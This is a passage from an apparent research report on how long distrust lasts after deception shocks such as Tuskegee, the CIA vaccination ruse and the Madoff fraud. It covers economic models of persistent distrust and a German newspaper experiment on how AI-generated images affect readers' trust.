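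For each standard deviation (680 km) nearer to Tuskegee, black men became 2.7 percentage points less likely to have seen a doctor in the past year. Their contacts with doctors fell by 20–30%. Fewer went into hospital, but they spent more nights there, which suggests they arrived sicker. Deaths from chronic diseases rose by 5–9% for a similar distance. Alsan and Wanamaker calculate that the disclosure reduced black men's life expectancy at age 45 by up to 1.5 years, about 35% of the gap between black and white men in 1980.

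Distrust of the Public Health Service was plainly warranted, but if these estimates are right, avoiding doctors in general was not. If doctors in general had been untrustworthy, avoiding them should have saved lives, but more men died.

The yearly figures on doctors' visits run from 1969 to 1977. The difference appeared with the disclosure and lasted through 1977. If its half-life were two years, less than a fifth of it would have remained by then, so a very quick recovery is unlikely. If its half-life were ten years, 71% would have remained, and the estimates are too imprecise to distinguish that from no recovery.

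The figures on deaths run to 1987, but they don't add ten years of evidence on trust, because a man who skipped his check-ups in 1974 might die of heart disease in 1985, long after he had started seeing a doctor again.

There is some doubt about how much of the change Tuskegee itself caused. Alsan and Wanamaker repeated the analysis of doctors' visits using distance from the centre of every other state. Tuskegee gave a larger effect than 92% of these placebos, so about four of the 49 other places gave an effect at least as large. Some of them would be expected to, since anyone near Georgia is also fairly near Alabama, but the result is less decisive than a conventional test would suggest. The difference between black and white men near Tuskegee was also unusual in 1969, one of only three years of data before the disclosure.

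But a more direct study, *The Legacy of Tuskegee and Trust in Medical Care* (Brandon, Isaac and LaVeist, 2005), surveyed people in Baltimore and found that those who knew about the Tuskegee study did not trust medical care less. Alsan and Wanamaker point out that critics have attacked its methods. The best evidence for their own finding is that black women, black boys and white men near Tuskegee showed no comparable drop in doctors' visits, and black men there went to the dentist slightly more often than before. A general decline in southern health care would have reduced at least some of these visits.

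### The CIA's vaccination ruse

In 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It recruited a local doctor to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign as cover for collecting DNA from the children inside. *The Guardian* exposed the ruse that July. The Pakistani Taliban then told parents that health workers were spies and that the polio vaccine was a plot to sterilise Muslims.

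*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) compares children who had reached the usual age for a vaccine before the news with children born later. It predicts that the drop in vaccination would be larger in districts with more support for Islamist parties, because more parents there would hear the Taliban's message and believe it. It counts a vaccination only if the interviewer could see it on the child's card, to avoid relying on parents' memories.

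Each additional standard deviation of Islamist support was associated with a drop of 5.8 percentage points in the share of children who had received a first dose of polio vaccine, which averaged 42%. Vaccination rates in districts with very high support (the 90th percentile) fell by 23–39% relative to those with very low support (the 10th percentile), depending on the vaccine. The drop in polio vaccination was 7.3 points for girls and 4.5 for boys, as one would expect if parents believed the sterilisation rumour, which was mainly about girls. Parents also took sick children to formal doctors less often.

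Pakistan's records show no matching decline in the number of vaccination drives, so the drop in vaccination came mainly from the parents. The drop was larger where more people relied on religious leaders, relatives and other informal sources for their news. Newspapers and television had reported the ruse widely, so if the revelation alone had caused the drop, it should have been larger among their audiences. The Taliban's campaign therefore seems to have mattered more. The case combines a one-time shock, the revelation, with continuing pressure from the campaign.

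Recovery nevertheless began within about a year. The effect was weaker among children born after mid-2012. By then, vaccination teams had started to enlist religious leaders who endorsed vaccines, which Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann suggest as one explanation but did not test. The improvement is more surprising because the Taliban began attacking health workers at around the same time, although the sample did not include the region with the worst violence.

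They don't report what share of the effect remained for these later children, but their polio figures allow a rough estimate. Each additional standard deviation of Islamist support was associated with 1.0 extra cases per district in 2011 and 0.62 in 2014. If extra cases were proportional to the loss of trust, 62% of that loss remained after three years, which implies a half-life of a little over four years. The margins of error are wide enough to allow for full recovery or none, and polio cases also depend on where the virus is circulating.

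The effect on trust reported in surveys was modest. Between 2005 and 2013, average trust in a range of institutions fell by 0.08 standard deviations more in provinces with above-average Islamist support than in the others, though much else happened in Pakistan during those eight years. A forecaster who looked only at this figure would have underestimated how many parents refused vaccination.

Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann conclude that trust can be regained. They contrast Pakistan with cases of medical malpractice, such as Tuskegee, where they say the harm has persisted over several generations. Alsan and Wanamaker's study of Tuskegee doesn't support that claim. It expressly left out later generations, partly because the AIDS epidemic would have made the effects hard to separate.

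### Madoff's victims and their neighbours

Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the NASDAQ stock exchange, spent years paying his older investors with money from newer ones. The fraud collapsed in December 2008. In *Trust Busting*, Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker (2018) used the court's list of more than 10,000 victims to study how people who lived near them reacted. They excluded Madoff's firm and any adviser alleged to have invested with him, so the results would reflect lost trust more than lost money.

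Investment advisers in areas with victims lost 6.7% of the assets they managed, relative to other advisers in the same state. Gurun and colleagues estimate that investors withdrew about $363 billion from other advisers because of Madoff's fraud. That is more than 20 times the victims' own losses, which later estimates put at $10 billion to $17 billion. At least 27% of the withdrawn money went into bank accounts.

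Word seems to have spread mainly between people who knew each other. Madoff had drawn many of his clients from the Jewish community, and withdrawals were concentrated in places with large Jewish populations. The rise in bank deposits faded out within about ten miles of the victims. National television covered the story everywhere, so it can't explain this local pattern. The financial crisis is a more serious alternative explanation because it happened at the same time, but when Gurun and colleagues compared areas of similar age, wealth and religious make-up, they found nearly the same effect, about 7%.

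Gurun and colleagues found no sign that investors had reversed the withdrawals up to four years later, and concluded that trust shocks have long-lasting effects on investment. But four years is too short to establish this. With a half-life of ten years, the 6.7% loss would have shrunk to 5.1%, a change too small to detect when the estimate has a standard error of about two percentage points. They would have had a fair chance of noticing a half-life of two years, which would have cut the loss to 1.7%.

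Money that stays in the bank is also weak evidence of continuing distrust. Someone who moved her savings in 2009 may have trusted advisers again by 2011 but never moved the money back. Exposed advisers were over 40% more likely to go out of business, and clients could not return to a firm that had closed.

Some of the distrust was warranted too. Madoff's regulator had missed a series of warnings, and investors who had thought such a fraud impossible were right to change their minds. A half-life for this kind of distrust would partly measure how quickly people forget that such frauds can happen and that regulators can miss them.

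The Madoff and Tuskegee cases also show how little we can predict from the rule that an effect lasts as long as its cause. If the cause was the news, the rule fails, because people learned of each deception within days and the effects lasted for years. If the cause was the hidden deception, the Tuskegee effect should last until about 2012, but no one has followed it nearly that far.

### Trust in the American government since 1958

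The longest yearly record of a fall in trust comes from American pollsters, who have asked since 1958 how often people trust the government in Washington to do what is right. That year, 73% said just about always or most of the time. The Pew Research Center collects the answers in *Public Trust in Government* (2025). The early figures below are from the National Election Study, an academic survey carried out around American elections.

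| Year | Trust the government | Points below 1964 | Share of the 1964–74 fall remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 77% | 0 | – |
| 1974 | 36% | 41 | 100% |
| 1980 | 25% | 52 | 127% |
| 1984 | 44% | 33 | 80% |
| 1994 | 21% | 56 | 137% |
| October 2001 | 54% | 23 | 56% |
| September 2025 | 17% | 60 | 146% |

Trust fell by 41 points in the decade of the Vietnam War and Watergate, the scandal that forced President Nixon to resign. That is more than 0.8 standard deviations, several times the gaps in the African and East German surveys. Of those points, 24 were lost by the autumn of 1972, when few voters were paying attention to Watergate. Vietnam, race riots and inflation all contributed to the decline, and since every American lived through them, no comparison group can separate their effects.

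The right-hand column treats 77% as the level trust would have kept without the shock, but nobody knows whether it would have. Pollsters didn't ask the question before 1958, and the early 1960s brought rapid growth and Cold War unity, so 1964 may have been an exceptional year. With a lower baseline of, say, 60%, trust would have fallen 24 points by 1974 and regained 18 of them, or three-quarters, by October 2001.

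The rebounds are large, but extrapolating them would have misled forecasters. Between 1980 and 1984 the gap below the 1964 level shrank from 52 points to 33, which implies a half-life of about six years. If the gap had kept closing at that rate, 66% of Americans would have trusted the government in 1994, but only 21% did. The surge in late 2001, after the attacks of 11 September, faded just as quickly, and since 2007 trust has rarely exceeded 30%.

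Trust rose when the economy improved or the country felt under attack and fell with new disappointments, so these swings don't look like a steady recovery from one shock. People also trust the government more when their own party holds the White House. Most of the present distrust must have later causes than Vietnam and Watergate, so it would be wrong to say that 146% of the damage from those events remained in 2025. The series does rule out the idea that trust returns to its old level by itself once a scandal is over.

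### Recessions

Economic recovery may explain some of the rebounds. In *Trust in Public Institutions over the Business Cycle*, Stevenson and Wolfers (2011) found that Americans' trust in banks, business and government rises and falls with the economy. They also found that during the recession that began in 2007, confidence in institutions, especially government and finance, fell more in countries where unemployment rose more.

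If unemployment causes the loss of trust, the loss should fade as people find work again, with roughly the same half-life as the recession. Stevenson and Wolfers published too soon to check this. American unemployment fell from 10% in 2009 to below 4% in 2019, but trust in the federal government was still only 17% that year. Either the damage outlasted the recession or something else, such as party conflict, was by then keeping trust low.

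The economic effect may also be smaller than the international comparison suggests. When Stevenson and Wolfers compared American states, confidence again fell more where unemployment rose more, but the effect was much smaller. This may be partly because comparing states misses any loss of confidence they all shared. Countries also differ in more ways than states do, and in some countries a banking collapse or a government's failure may have caused both the unemployment and the distrust.

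A forecaster needs this result mainly to set the baseline. A recession in the next few years would probably lower institutional trust, and a forecaster who didn't adjust for unemployment would attribute the drop to whatever else was happening, including AI deception.

### Cooperation after war

*Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman, Chytilová and colleagues, 2016) reviewed nearly 20 studies of surveys and behavioural experiments and found that war tended to increase trust at the local level. In Sierra Leone, for example, people from households that had suffered more violence during the civil war were later more likely to attend community meetings and join local groups.

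These studies don't show that trust recovered, because they compare people who saw more of a war with people who saw less, nearly always without measurements from before it. A whole country could have become less trusting while its worst-hit villagers became more cooperative with each other. Survivors who stayed in their village may also have been more cooperative to begin with than those who fled, though Bauer and colleagues doubt that such explanations account for the whole pattern.

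Much of the extra cooperation may be limited to people's own group, like the "bonding trust" near pogrom sites in the former Pale of Settlement. Bauer and colleagues see some signs of this and warn that such cooperation need not promote peace.

Rwanda is a better test of whether trust between groups can be rebuilt. In 1994 Hutu extremists led the killing of hundreds of thousands of people, mostly Tutsi, in about 100 days. The government that took power afterwards used the radio to promote a single Rwandan identity. In *Erasing Ethnicity?*, Blouin and Mukand (2019) compared villages where radio reception differed because of the country's mountains. In experiments roughly two decades after the genocide, villagers with better reception trusted members of the other ethnic group more, were more willing to meet them face to face, and thought of people less in terms of ethnicity.

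This is evidence that a sustained campaign raised trust above what it would otherwise have been, which the Pakistani study could not establish for religious leaders. Rwandans might still hide hostility because the authorities punish ethnic talk. Blouin and Mukand designed the experiments partly to get around this, and they argue that the change is more than cosmetic. But they estimated how much trust the radio added, and nobody knows how much there was before 1994 or, therefore, what share of the loss Rwandans have recovered. A rise in trust after government propaganda also doesn't show that people now judge each other more accurately.

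### Observed recoveries

The table marks a case "too early" if its follow-up could not have distinguished a ten-year half-life from a permanent loss. Only the American series on trust in government covers as long a period as the comparisons of East and West Germans since reunification, but it has no comparison group.

| Case | Trust affected | Length of shock | Length of follow-up | Share of first effect remaining |
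|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuskegee disclosure | Doctors, judged by visits | News in 1972 of a 40-year deception | 5 years (15 for deaths) | No clear fading: **too early** |
| CIA vaccination ruse | Vaccines and health workers | A few months, then continuing propaganda | Just over 1 year for vaccination, 3 for polio cases | Less than all for vaccination, about 62% for polio cases: **too early** |
| Madoff fraud | Investment advisers, judged by withdrawals | News in December 2008 of a fraud lasting years | Up to 4 years | No reversal found: **too early** |
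| Vietnam and Watergate | Federal government | About 10 years | 51 years | 80% in 1984, 56% in 2001, over 100% in 2025, with new causes added |
| Recession of 2007–09 | Government, banks and business | 18 months | About 2 years | Not measured: **too early** |
| Civil wars | Local cooperation more than trust | Usually years | Varies by study | No loss found: exposed people cooperated more |
| Rwandan genocide | Trust between ethnic groups | About 100 days | About 20 years | Unknown, with no measurement from before 1994 |

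## Why distrust lasts or fades

Most studies that follow a trust shock from the start end too early to show how long the distrust lasts, but forecasters can make a better guess if they know what sustains it. Economists have built several models of what sustains distrust. Some imply that it never ends and others that it ends without outside help, and the models also differ on whether distrustful people are making a mistake.

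### The learning trap

People who stop dealing with strangers can't find out that strangers are honest. Suppose that trusting a stranger gains 1 if the stranger is honest and loses 2 if not. If *p* is the chance of honesty, the average gain is

*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 2

which is positive only if *p* exceeds 2/3.

A trader would gain 0.4 per deal on average by trusting strangers, because 80% of them are honest. But a shock has left him as pessimistic, and as sure of it, as if he had dealt with ten strangers and four had cheated him. He puts the chance that a stranger is honest at 0.6, expects to lose 0.2 per deal, and stops dealing with strangers. He then learns nothing more about them, so his estimate stays at 0.6 for life.

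Now suppose that he still sees how strangers behave, perhaps because his job forces him to deal with them. After *n* cases at the true rate, his estimate is

(6 + 0.8*n*) / (10 + *n*)

After five cases, four of them honest, the estimate is 10/15, or 2/3, and another honest case would raise it. Five cases take about five weeks if he meets one a week, but 20 years if he meets one every four years, as he might when choosing a pension adviser or a business partner.

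Recovery also depends on how firmly someone holds the belief. If the shock had left him as sure as someone who had seen 100 cases, 60 of them honest, he would need 50 new cases instead of five. That would take about a year at one case a week, or 200 years at one every four years.

Real cases don't arrive in such neat proportions, and luck matters most to someone who learns only from the people he chooses to trust. Suppose the trader gives up for good once his estimate falls to 2/3 or below. Each honest partner moves him one step away from giving up, and each cheat moves him two steps towards it. With 80% of strangers honest, his chance of eventually giving up depends on where he starts.

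| Belief after the shock | Chance of giving up for good |
|---|---|
| 8 honest cases in 10 (the true rate) | 15% |
| 7 in 10 | 50% |
| 6 in 10 | 100% |

The middle row should worry a forecaster because the damage grows after its cause has gone. Just after the shock, everyone with the belief in that row is still willing to trust strangers, but a fifth of them stop after their first deal, and half have stopped by the end. A survey in the first weeks would miss most of the damage.

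*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) studies a general form of this problem, known as the hot stove effect. People who overrate something keep trying it and discover their mistake, but people who underrate it stay away and never find out. Denrell proves that the bias arises even if a bad impression only makes people try the thing less often. In his example, a learner takes two samples of something whose average value is zero, then ten more if the first results were good but only one more if they were bad. About 59% of such learners end up underrating it. The bias disappears as samples accumulate, so people who reduce contact still recover, though more slowly, unless they avoid the thing completely.

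The trader is short-sighted, however. Someone who expected to make many more deals might accept a probable loss on one to learn from it, and would then escape the trap even with a somewhat lower belief.

### When nobody finds out

So far the trader has always learned whether a stranger was honest, and contact helps only when he does. If he finds out in only one case in ten, he needs about 50 cases instead of five. If he never finds out, as with a recording whose origin nobody traces, his estimate stays at 0.6 no matter how many cases he meets.

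He may also hear about dishonesty more often than about honesty, because an exposed lie makes a good story and people rarely announce that an ordinary statement was true. Suppose that 20 of every 100 strangers cheat, and that he learns of all 20 but can confirm the honesty of only 20 of the other 80. His estimate will drift from 0.6 towards 0.5, and the more strangers he meets, the more firmly he will distrust them. He could correct for this if he knew how much more often cheating is discovered than honesty is confirmed, but few people know that.

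The opposite mistake is for a person to count everyone he hasn't caught cheating as honest. Suppose half of all strangers are now cheats and he catches half of those. Three-quarters of strangers will look honest to him, so he will trust strangers and lose 0.5 per deal on average. Polls would show a recovery in trust, even though he would be better off distrusting strangers.

Real people may treat an unverified case differently than these calculations assume. But the calculations give forecasters a reason to ask how often people learn the truth, as well as how often they encounter the thing they distrust.

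### Cautious parents

The learning trap can outlast the people in it if children start from their parents' beliefs rather than forming their own from scratch. *Social Capital as Good Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2007) models this inheritance to explain how self-government in the medieval cities of northern Italy could still be raising trust there more than 500 years later.

In their model, young adults choose whether to hand their savings to a stranger. In one numerical example, an investment of €100 returns €150 from an honest partner and €10 from a cheat. People don't know whether they live in a society where 80% are honest or one where only 10% are. Investing returns €122 on average in the honest society and €24 in the dishonest one. Only those who invest learn which society they live in, and they can use that knowledge for a second investment later in life.

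A young adult is better off investing if the chance that most people are honest is above 63%, partly because investing teaches them whether others are honest, which is useful later. Parents require a 78% chance, because they worry about their children's first investment and ignore what it would teach them. A parent who is 70% sure that most people are honest will therefore raise a child who is too cautious to invest. That child never learns that others can be trusted and passes on the same caution. If people start out thinking an honest society and a dishonest one are equally likely, nobody invests, even though 80% of them are honest.

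A temporary change can have permanent effects in this model. Guiso and colleagues simulated 40 generations and temporarily raised the return from an honest partner from €150 to €200. When the increase lasted three generations, about 75 years, only 19% of family lines ended up never investing, and when it lasted eight generations, only 2% did. Families that had learned to trust kept trusting after the return fell back.

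In these simulations, a longer shock changes more families but doesn't make the change last longer, because the change is already permanent. That contradicts the rule that an effect lasts about as long as its cause. Guiso and colleagues simulated only a shock that raised trust. By the same logic, a shock that pushed families below the threshold should lower trust permanently, while a milder negative shock should wear off as people invest and learn.

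The evidence for the model is modest. In the World Values Survey, trust is about five percentage points higher at age 60 than at 30, and it rises with age almost twice as steeply in high-trust countries as in low-trust ones. The model predicts this pattern if people start out too cautious and only those who take risks discover that they were. But the surveys compare people of different ages at one time, so older people may trust more because they grew up in more trusting times, as Guiso and colleagues acknowledge.

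They also found in the German household panel that trusting parents tend to have trusting children. They interpret the regression's negative constant as a sign that parents teach more caution than they feel. But the constant means only that fewer than half of the most distrustful parents' children are trusting, which would also be true if parents passed on exactly what they believed.

The model leaves out small, frequent dealings. Guiso and colleagues say that people would learn at once how trustworthy others are if they could make endless deals. They defend the omission by arguing that important choices, such as a career or a marriage, are rare, and that a clever cheat behaves well when little is at stake. This argument works for pension funds, but less well for neighbours, because people can observe them every day.

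### Weak laws that justify distrust

In the model of cautious parents, most people are honest and distrust is a mistake. *The Scope of Cooperation* (Tabellini, 2007) describes a society in which distrust is correct because people do cheat.

He places people around a circle, where distance can stand for kinship or social difference as well as geography. Each person meets one other and can cooperate or cheat. Cheating brings a material gain but also guilt, which is strongest towards people close by. If everyone has the same conscience, people cooperate up to a distance of

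(ln *d* − ln *w*) / *θ*

where *d* is the guilt from cheating someone right next to them, *w* is the gain from cheating someone who cooperates, and *θ* is the rate at which guilt fades with distance. Better courts reduce *w*. If *d* is 4 and *θ* is 1, raising *w* from 1 to 2 cuts the distance from 1.39 to 0.69. People go on cooperating with relatives and close neighbours but cheat half of those they used to treat fairly.

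Values then adjust to behaviour. Parents choose how widely their children should feel bound to be fair, and teaching them to be fair to strangers makes more sense if strangers will be fair in return. When enforcement gets worse, people immediately cheat more, and parents gradually teach their children to be fair to fewer people, which leads to still more cheating.

Courts could break this cycle, but voters decide how strong the courts are. Strict enforcement helps people who would have cooperated anyway and can hurt those who cheat. Tabellini finds that a society that starts with mostly narrow values therefore votes for weak enforcement, which keeps its values narrow, while one that starts with mostly broad values keeps strong courts and fair dealing. If the starting mix is in between, the outcome depends on what people expect.

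Under this mechanism a gap in trust has no half-life, because it lasts until something outside the model changes enforcement. Most of the distrust is also warranted, so it isn't epistemic damage. Weak enforcement and inherited caution can both operate at once, as they seem to in Africa.

The vicious circle of votes and values is a poor explanation for some very old effects because it depends on people voting. Guiso and colleagues point out that Italians lost the vote when the free cities fell and regained it only about 400 years later. The circle can't have operated in between, though parents could have gone on teaching their children caution.

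### A group with a bad name

Cheating can also persist without any change in values. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993) explains how a group's bad name gives its members little reason to behave well. When a client can't fully check an official's record, the client judges the official partly by what officials in general have done. Clients then distrust honest newcomers because of what their predecessors did.

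Suppose that 30% of officials are always honest, 10% always take bribes and 60% take them only when it benefits them. Past bribery comes to light half the time. Clients face the same stakes as the trader, so they trust an official with a clean record only if the chance of honesty is above 2/3. In normal times, if everyone in the 60% behaves well to protect a good record, that chance is about 94%.

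Then for one year bribes become so large that all of the 60% take them. From then on they have a past to hide and less to lose, so they keep taking bribes. If 5% of officials leave each year, an official with a clean record in the following year has only a 49% chance of being honest. Even if every newcomer who has a choice behaves honestly, that chance stays below 2/3 until the ninth year. If 20% leave each year, it passes 2/3 in the second year.

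The length of this wait affects whether newcomers choose to be honest. If they must turn down bribes for eight years before anyone trusts them, many will take the money instead, and each later cohort will face the same wait. Tirole shows that under these conditions a single bad year leads to permanent corruption, which continues long after the people responsible have gone.

A single good year doesn't reverse the distrust. A one-year crackdown stops bribery for that year, but newcomers still face a long wait for clients' trust, so they start taking bribes when the crackdown ends. Enforcement has to last long enough to make clean records believable. Tirole calls this asymmetry an example, not a general law.

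Better information can prevent the trap. If clients could see each official's record, they would immediately trust the honest ones, whatever the others had done. But if they could see nothing, honesty would earn no reward and nobody in the 60% would behave honestly. In a variant of the model, buyers never learn which worker built their car, but the manufacturer knows and can fire careless workers. A group can therefore rebuild its reputation by policing its own members, provided that membership is worth keeping.

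### Forgetting who started it

Models of permanent distrust can't explain why hostile groups often make peace eventually. *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) suggests that old hostility becomes less informative as time passes.

In their model, two groups take turns acting, and a new generation makes each decision. Either group might be truly hostile, though probably neither is. Each generation sees only whether the other group's last move looked friendly, and friendly moves sometimes look hostile. A generation that sees a hostile-looking move responds with hostility, and the other group replies in kind, so one misunderstanding starts a spiral of hostility.

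The spiral ends because people understand that misunderstandings happen. The more turns have passed, the more chances there have been for one of them to start a fight between peaceful groups. After *t* turns, a generation that sees hostility puts the chance that the other group is truly hostile at

*μ* / [*μ* + (1 − *μ*)(1 − (1 − *π*)^*t*)]

where *μ* is the chance before any evidence and *π* is the chance that one side misreads a friendly move.

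Suppose both are 10% and that, compared with fighting on, a friendly move gains 1 if the other side is peaceful and loses 2 if it is hostile. A generation will risk peace only if it puts the chance of true hostility below about 26%. After one turn the chance is 53%, so the fighting continues. By the fourth turn it has fallen to 24%, so the generation makes a friendly move. If the other group is also peaceful and reads the move correctly, peace returns until the next misunderstanding.

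When misunderstandings are rarer, spirals of hostility start less often but are harder to end. If the chance of misreading a move is 1% instead of 10%, a hostile act is much stronger evidence of real hostility, so the groups retry peace only every 26 turns.

Forgetting can both prolong a conflict and help end it. A group that remembered starting the fight would know that the other side was only responding and would make peace at once, so forgetting this keeps the spiral going. But a later generation that doesn't know how the fight started can conclude that it was probably a mistake. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that groups still try peace again if people remember a limited number of past events or grievances. They contrast this with a model by Rohner, Thoenig and Zilibotti in which information keeps accumulating and the groups end up in permanent war or permanent peace. Their later review,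 *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2023), discusses how gradual learning about an opponent can produce spirals, traps or cycles.

Their historical examples show that conflicts end, but not that they end for this reason. In Colombia, a power-sharing agreement in 1957 stopped a long series of civil wars between Liberals and Conservatives. Sharing power gave both parties something to gain from peace even if they remembered every grievance. The model also requires two sides that can retaliate, so it explains little about a patient who avoids doctors.

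### Rules that no longer fit

Parents had good reason to teach their children caution when informers were everywhere, but that advice may be bad thirty years later. Giuliano and Nunn (2021) argue in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* that people follow inherited rules less where conditions often change between generations.

In their model, some people copy a random member of the previous generation, which costs nothing, while others pay to find out what works now. Copying does well when conditions are stable and many of the people copied have checked for themselves. The two ways of choosing do equally well when the share of copiers is

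(*k* − *Δ*) / [*k*(1 − *Δ*)]

where *k* is the cost of finding out as a fraction of what the right choice is worth, and *Δ* is the chance of an upheaval in each generation.

The model also implies a half-life for outdated rules. If conditions change once and then stay the same, only copiers can still follow the outdated rule, and only if the person they copied followed it. The share of the population following the rule is therefore multiplied by the share of copiers in every generation. If finding out the right choice uses up half the benefit of making it, and a generation lasts 30 years, the results are as follows.

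| Chance of an upheaval per generation | Share who copy | Half-life of an outdated rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | about 380 years |
| 20% | 75% | about 70 years |
| 40% | 33% | about 20 years |

Inherited distrust could thus last for centuries in a static society and for a few decades in a changeable one. Giuliano and Nunn consider it consistent with this that antisemitism persisted less in German trading towns. But the model assumes that anyone willing to make the effort can find out the truth. Where nobody can check who is honest, distrust lasts longer than the half-lives in the table suggest.

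The direct tests concern traditions other than trust. Giuliano and Nunn used tree rings, ice cores and other records to estimate how much the climate varied across 20-year generations from 500 to 1900. People whose ancestors lived with more variation said that tradition mattered less to them. The children of immigrants from places with more variable climates were less likely to marry someone of the same ancestry or to speak their family's language at home.

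Some of these results are disputed. In *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2024) compared the original article's descriptions of its regressions on individuals with the computer code and counted 26 mistakes. After they corrected the 14 they could, nine of 17 main estimates were indistinguishable from zero. Some corrections removed a quarter or more of the observations, which makes any estimate less precise, but one estimate of the effect on language also shrank from 0.77 to 0.43. Giuliano and Nunn (2024) replied in *A Note on "Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change"* that their tables are correct, that their samples are the natural ones and that their conclusions survive each alternative. A forecaster can reasonably expect inherited distrust to fade faster in a changing society, but shouldn't estimate a half-life for trust from these data.

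### Conditions that lengthen or shorten distrust

- Distrust lasts longer where people can avoid those they distrust or seldom meet them, because they see too few honest cases to change their minds. Frequent dealings that people can't avoid shorten it.
- If people can't check who was honest, contact doesn't help. If they hear of lies more often than of honest dealings, contact makes distrust worse.
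- A belief that rests on long experience takes more evidence to overturn than one that rests on a few cases.
- Parents can carry distrust into the next generation, especially if they fear their children's first mistakes more than they value what the children would learn.
- Weak enforcement keeps distrust alive by keeping it correct, particularly where many voters profit from cheating.
- A bad name lasts longer in a group with slow turnover and hidden individual records. Visible records shorten it, as does a group that expels its cheats.
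- Hostility between groups ends sooner where both sides know that misunderstandings are common and neither is sure who began.
- Inherited distrust fades faster where conditions change between generations, provided that people can find out what is true now.

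## What AI deception has done to trust so far

To apply these conditions to AI, a forecaster needs to know how far synthetic media have already lowered trust and whether trust has begun to recover. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that question people within minutes of showing them a fake, a warning about fakes, or a politician's false claim that a report is fake. An experiment at a German newspaper, however, followed readers for months.

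### A quiz for newspaper readers

In February and March 2025 the Süddeutsche Zeitung (SZ), Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper, invited its subscribers and some visitors to its website to take a picture quiz. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, randomly assigned each reader to one of two versions. One showed three pairs of pictures and asked which picture AI had generated, and the other showed three pairs of real photographs and asked which countries they came from.

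Readers answered 88% of the country questions correctly but only 28% of the AI questions. With four options for each pair (left, right, both or neither), guessing would have given 25%. Readers learned from the quiz, which contained no false statements, that they couldn't tell these fakes from photographs.

In July 2026, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) presented fuller results under the same title, covering 17,199 readers, of whom 94% were subscribers. After the quiz, readers rated from 0 to 6 how problematic it is that people can now create and spread convincing disinformation so easily. Those who had taken the country quiz averaged about 5.5 and those who had taken the AI quiz about 5.7, a difference of 0.31 standard deviations. The difference might have been larger if fewer readers had already been near the top of the scale.

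Trust fell much less. Readers rated six news sources from 0 to 3: the SZ itself, the public broadcasters ARD and ZDF, the tabloid *Bild*, X, Instagram and TikTok. The AI quiz lowered trust in each by about 0.05 sd. The 2025 paper reports a fall of 0.1 sd, roughly what the later figures show for an index averaging the six ratings. Both numbers describe the same small drop, which usually looks larger in standard deviations of the average because people differ less in their average rating than in their ratings of most single sources. A forecaster predicting answers to a single survey question should use 0.05 sd, or a little over two percentage points if a third of people say yes.

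The SZ was as reliable after the four-minute quiz as before it, so most of the lost trust in the newspaper looks unwarranted. Readers might reasonably conclude that editors can be fooled by such pictures too, but that justifies a small loss of trust at most. Lower trust in pictures on TikTok is easier to justify.

Readers' behavior after the quiz moved in the opposite direction. Campante and colleagues linked about 6,000 readers to records of their visits and subscriptions. In the three days after the quiz, those who had taken the AI version visited the SZ's pages 2.5% more often than the others. Five months later, about 3% of them had cancelled their subscriptions, compared with about 4% of the others, a reduction the economists estimate at roughly a third.

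Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which AI makes every news source less accurate, but a good newspaper can limit the damage. Readers then trust the newspaper less but need it more, because the alternatives have lost more accuracy. The data fit this model fairly well. The extra visits came from people who already read the SZ heavily, and the increase was in politics and economics, not sport. Readers did not click on more articles about AI, so curiosity about the subject is an unlikely explanation.

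People may stop following the news, which is one form of epistemic damage, but here they followed it more. Subscribers to a respected newspaper, though, have an obvious place to turn when they worry about fakes. People who get their news from a video feed might just stop following it, and light readers of the SZ did not visit more often after the quiz.

### How quickly the effect wore off

The visits provide the only direct measurements of an effect fading after an AI warning.

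| Days after the quiz | Extra visits per day | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.085 | ±0.08 |
| 6–10 | 0.063 | ±0.08 |
| 11–15 | 0.051 | ±0.09 |
| 16–20 | 0.033 | ±0.09 |

The effect shrinks by 62% between the first and last rows, whose midpoints are 15 days apart, which implies a half-life of about 11 days. The decline is smooth partly by luck, because only the first figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. The cancellations also suggest that some effect lasted longer. The difference in the share of readers still subscribing grew from 0.4 percentage points after two months to 1.2 after five, so readers who had taken the AI quiz were apparently still cancelling less often in the spring and summer.

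Neither figure measures trust. Campante and colleagues measured attitudes in a February 2026 follow-up survey of 1,683 people from a different sample. Concern about disinformation was no higher among those who had been shown the AI material (a difference of −0.017 sd, p = 0.77).

The upper end of the margin of error around this estimate is about 0.09 sd. If the extra concern had shrunk from 0.31 sd to 0.09 sd over the eleven or twelve months since the first quiz, it would have halved about 1.8 times, giving a half-life of under about seven months. The half-life could be much shorter, because the remaining effect may be smaller than 0.09 sd.

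This calculation assumes that the follow-up sample saw the AI material in early 2025, but Campante and colleagues give no date. In the meantime they had run another trial, registered as *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (Campante et al., 2025), which sent an article and quiz on spotting fake videos to a third of about 150,000 SZ subscribers around the end of September 2025. If the follow-up sample came from that trial, only about five months had passed, and the half-life would be under three months. That estimate also assumes that the article raised concern as much as the original quiz did, but learning to spot fakes might have reassured some readers.

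A larger problem is that the gap could have closed even if the readers who took the quiz stayed just as worried. The comparison group kept encountering synthetic media, and a year of it may have worried them as much as the quiz worried the others. The same ambiguity arose with the German trading towns.

If the comparison group had caught up, concern across the whole follow-up sample should have averaged about 5.7, the level among readers who took the AI quiz in 2025. It averaged 5.44, slightly below even the 2025 comparison group. This makes catching up less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the follow-up sample consisted of different people, who may have been less worried to begin with.

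The follow-up is much less informative about trust than about concern.

| News source | Fall in trust, early 2025 (0–3 scale) | Fall in trust, February 2026 | Margin of error, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SZ | 0.019 | none (rise of 0.005) | ±0.01 |
| ARD and ZDF | 0.023 | 0.009 | ±0.03 |
| *Bild* | 0.049 | 0.007 | ±0.07 |
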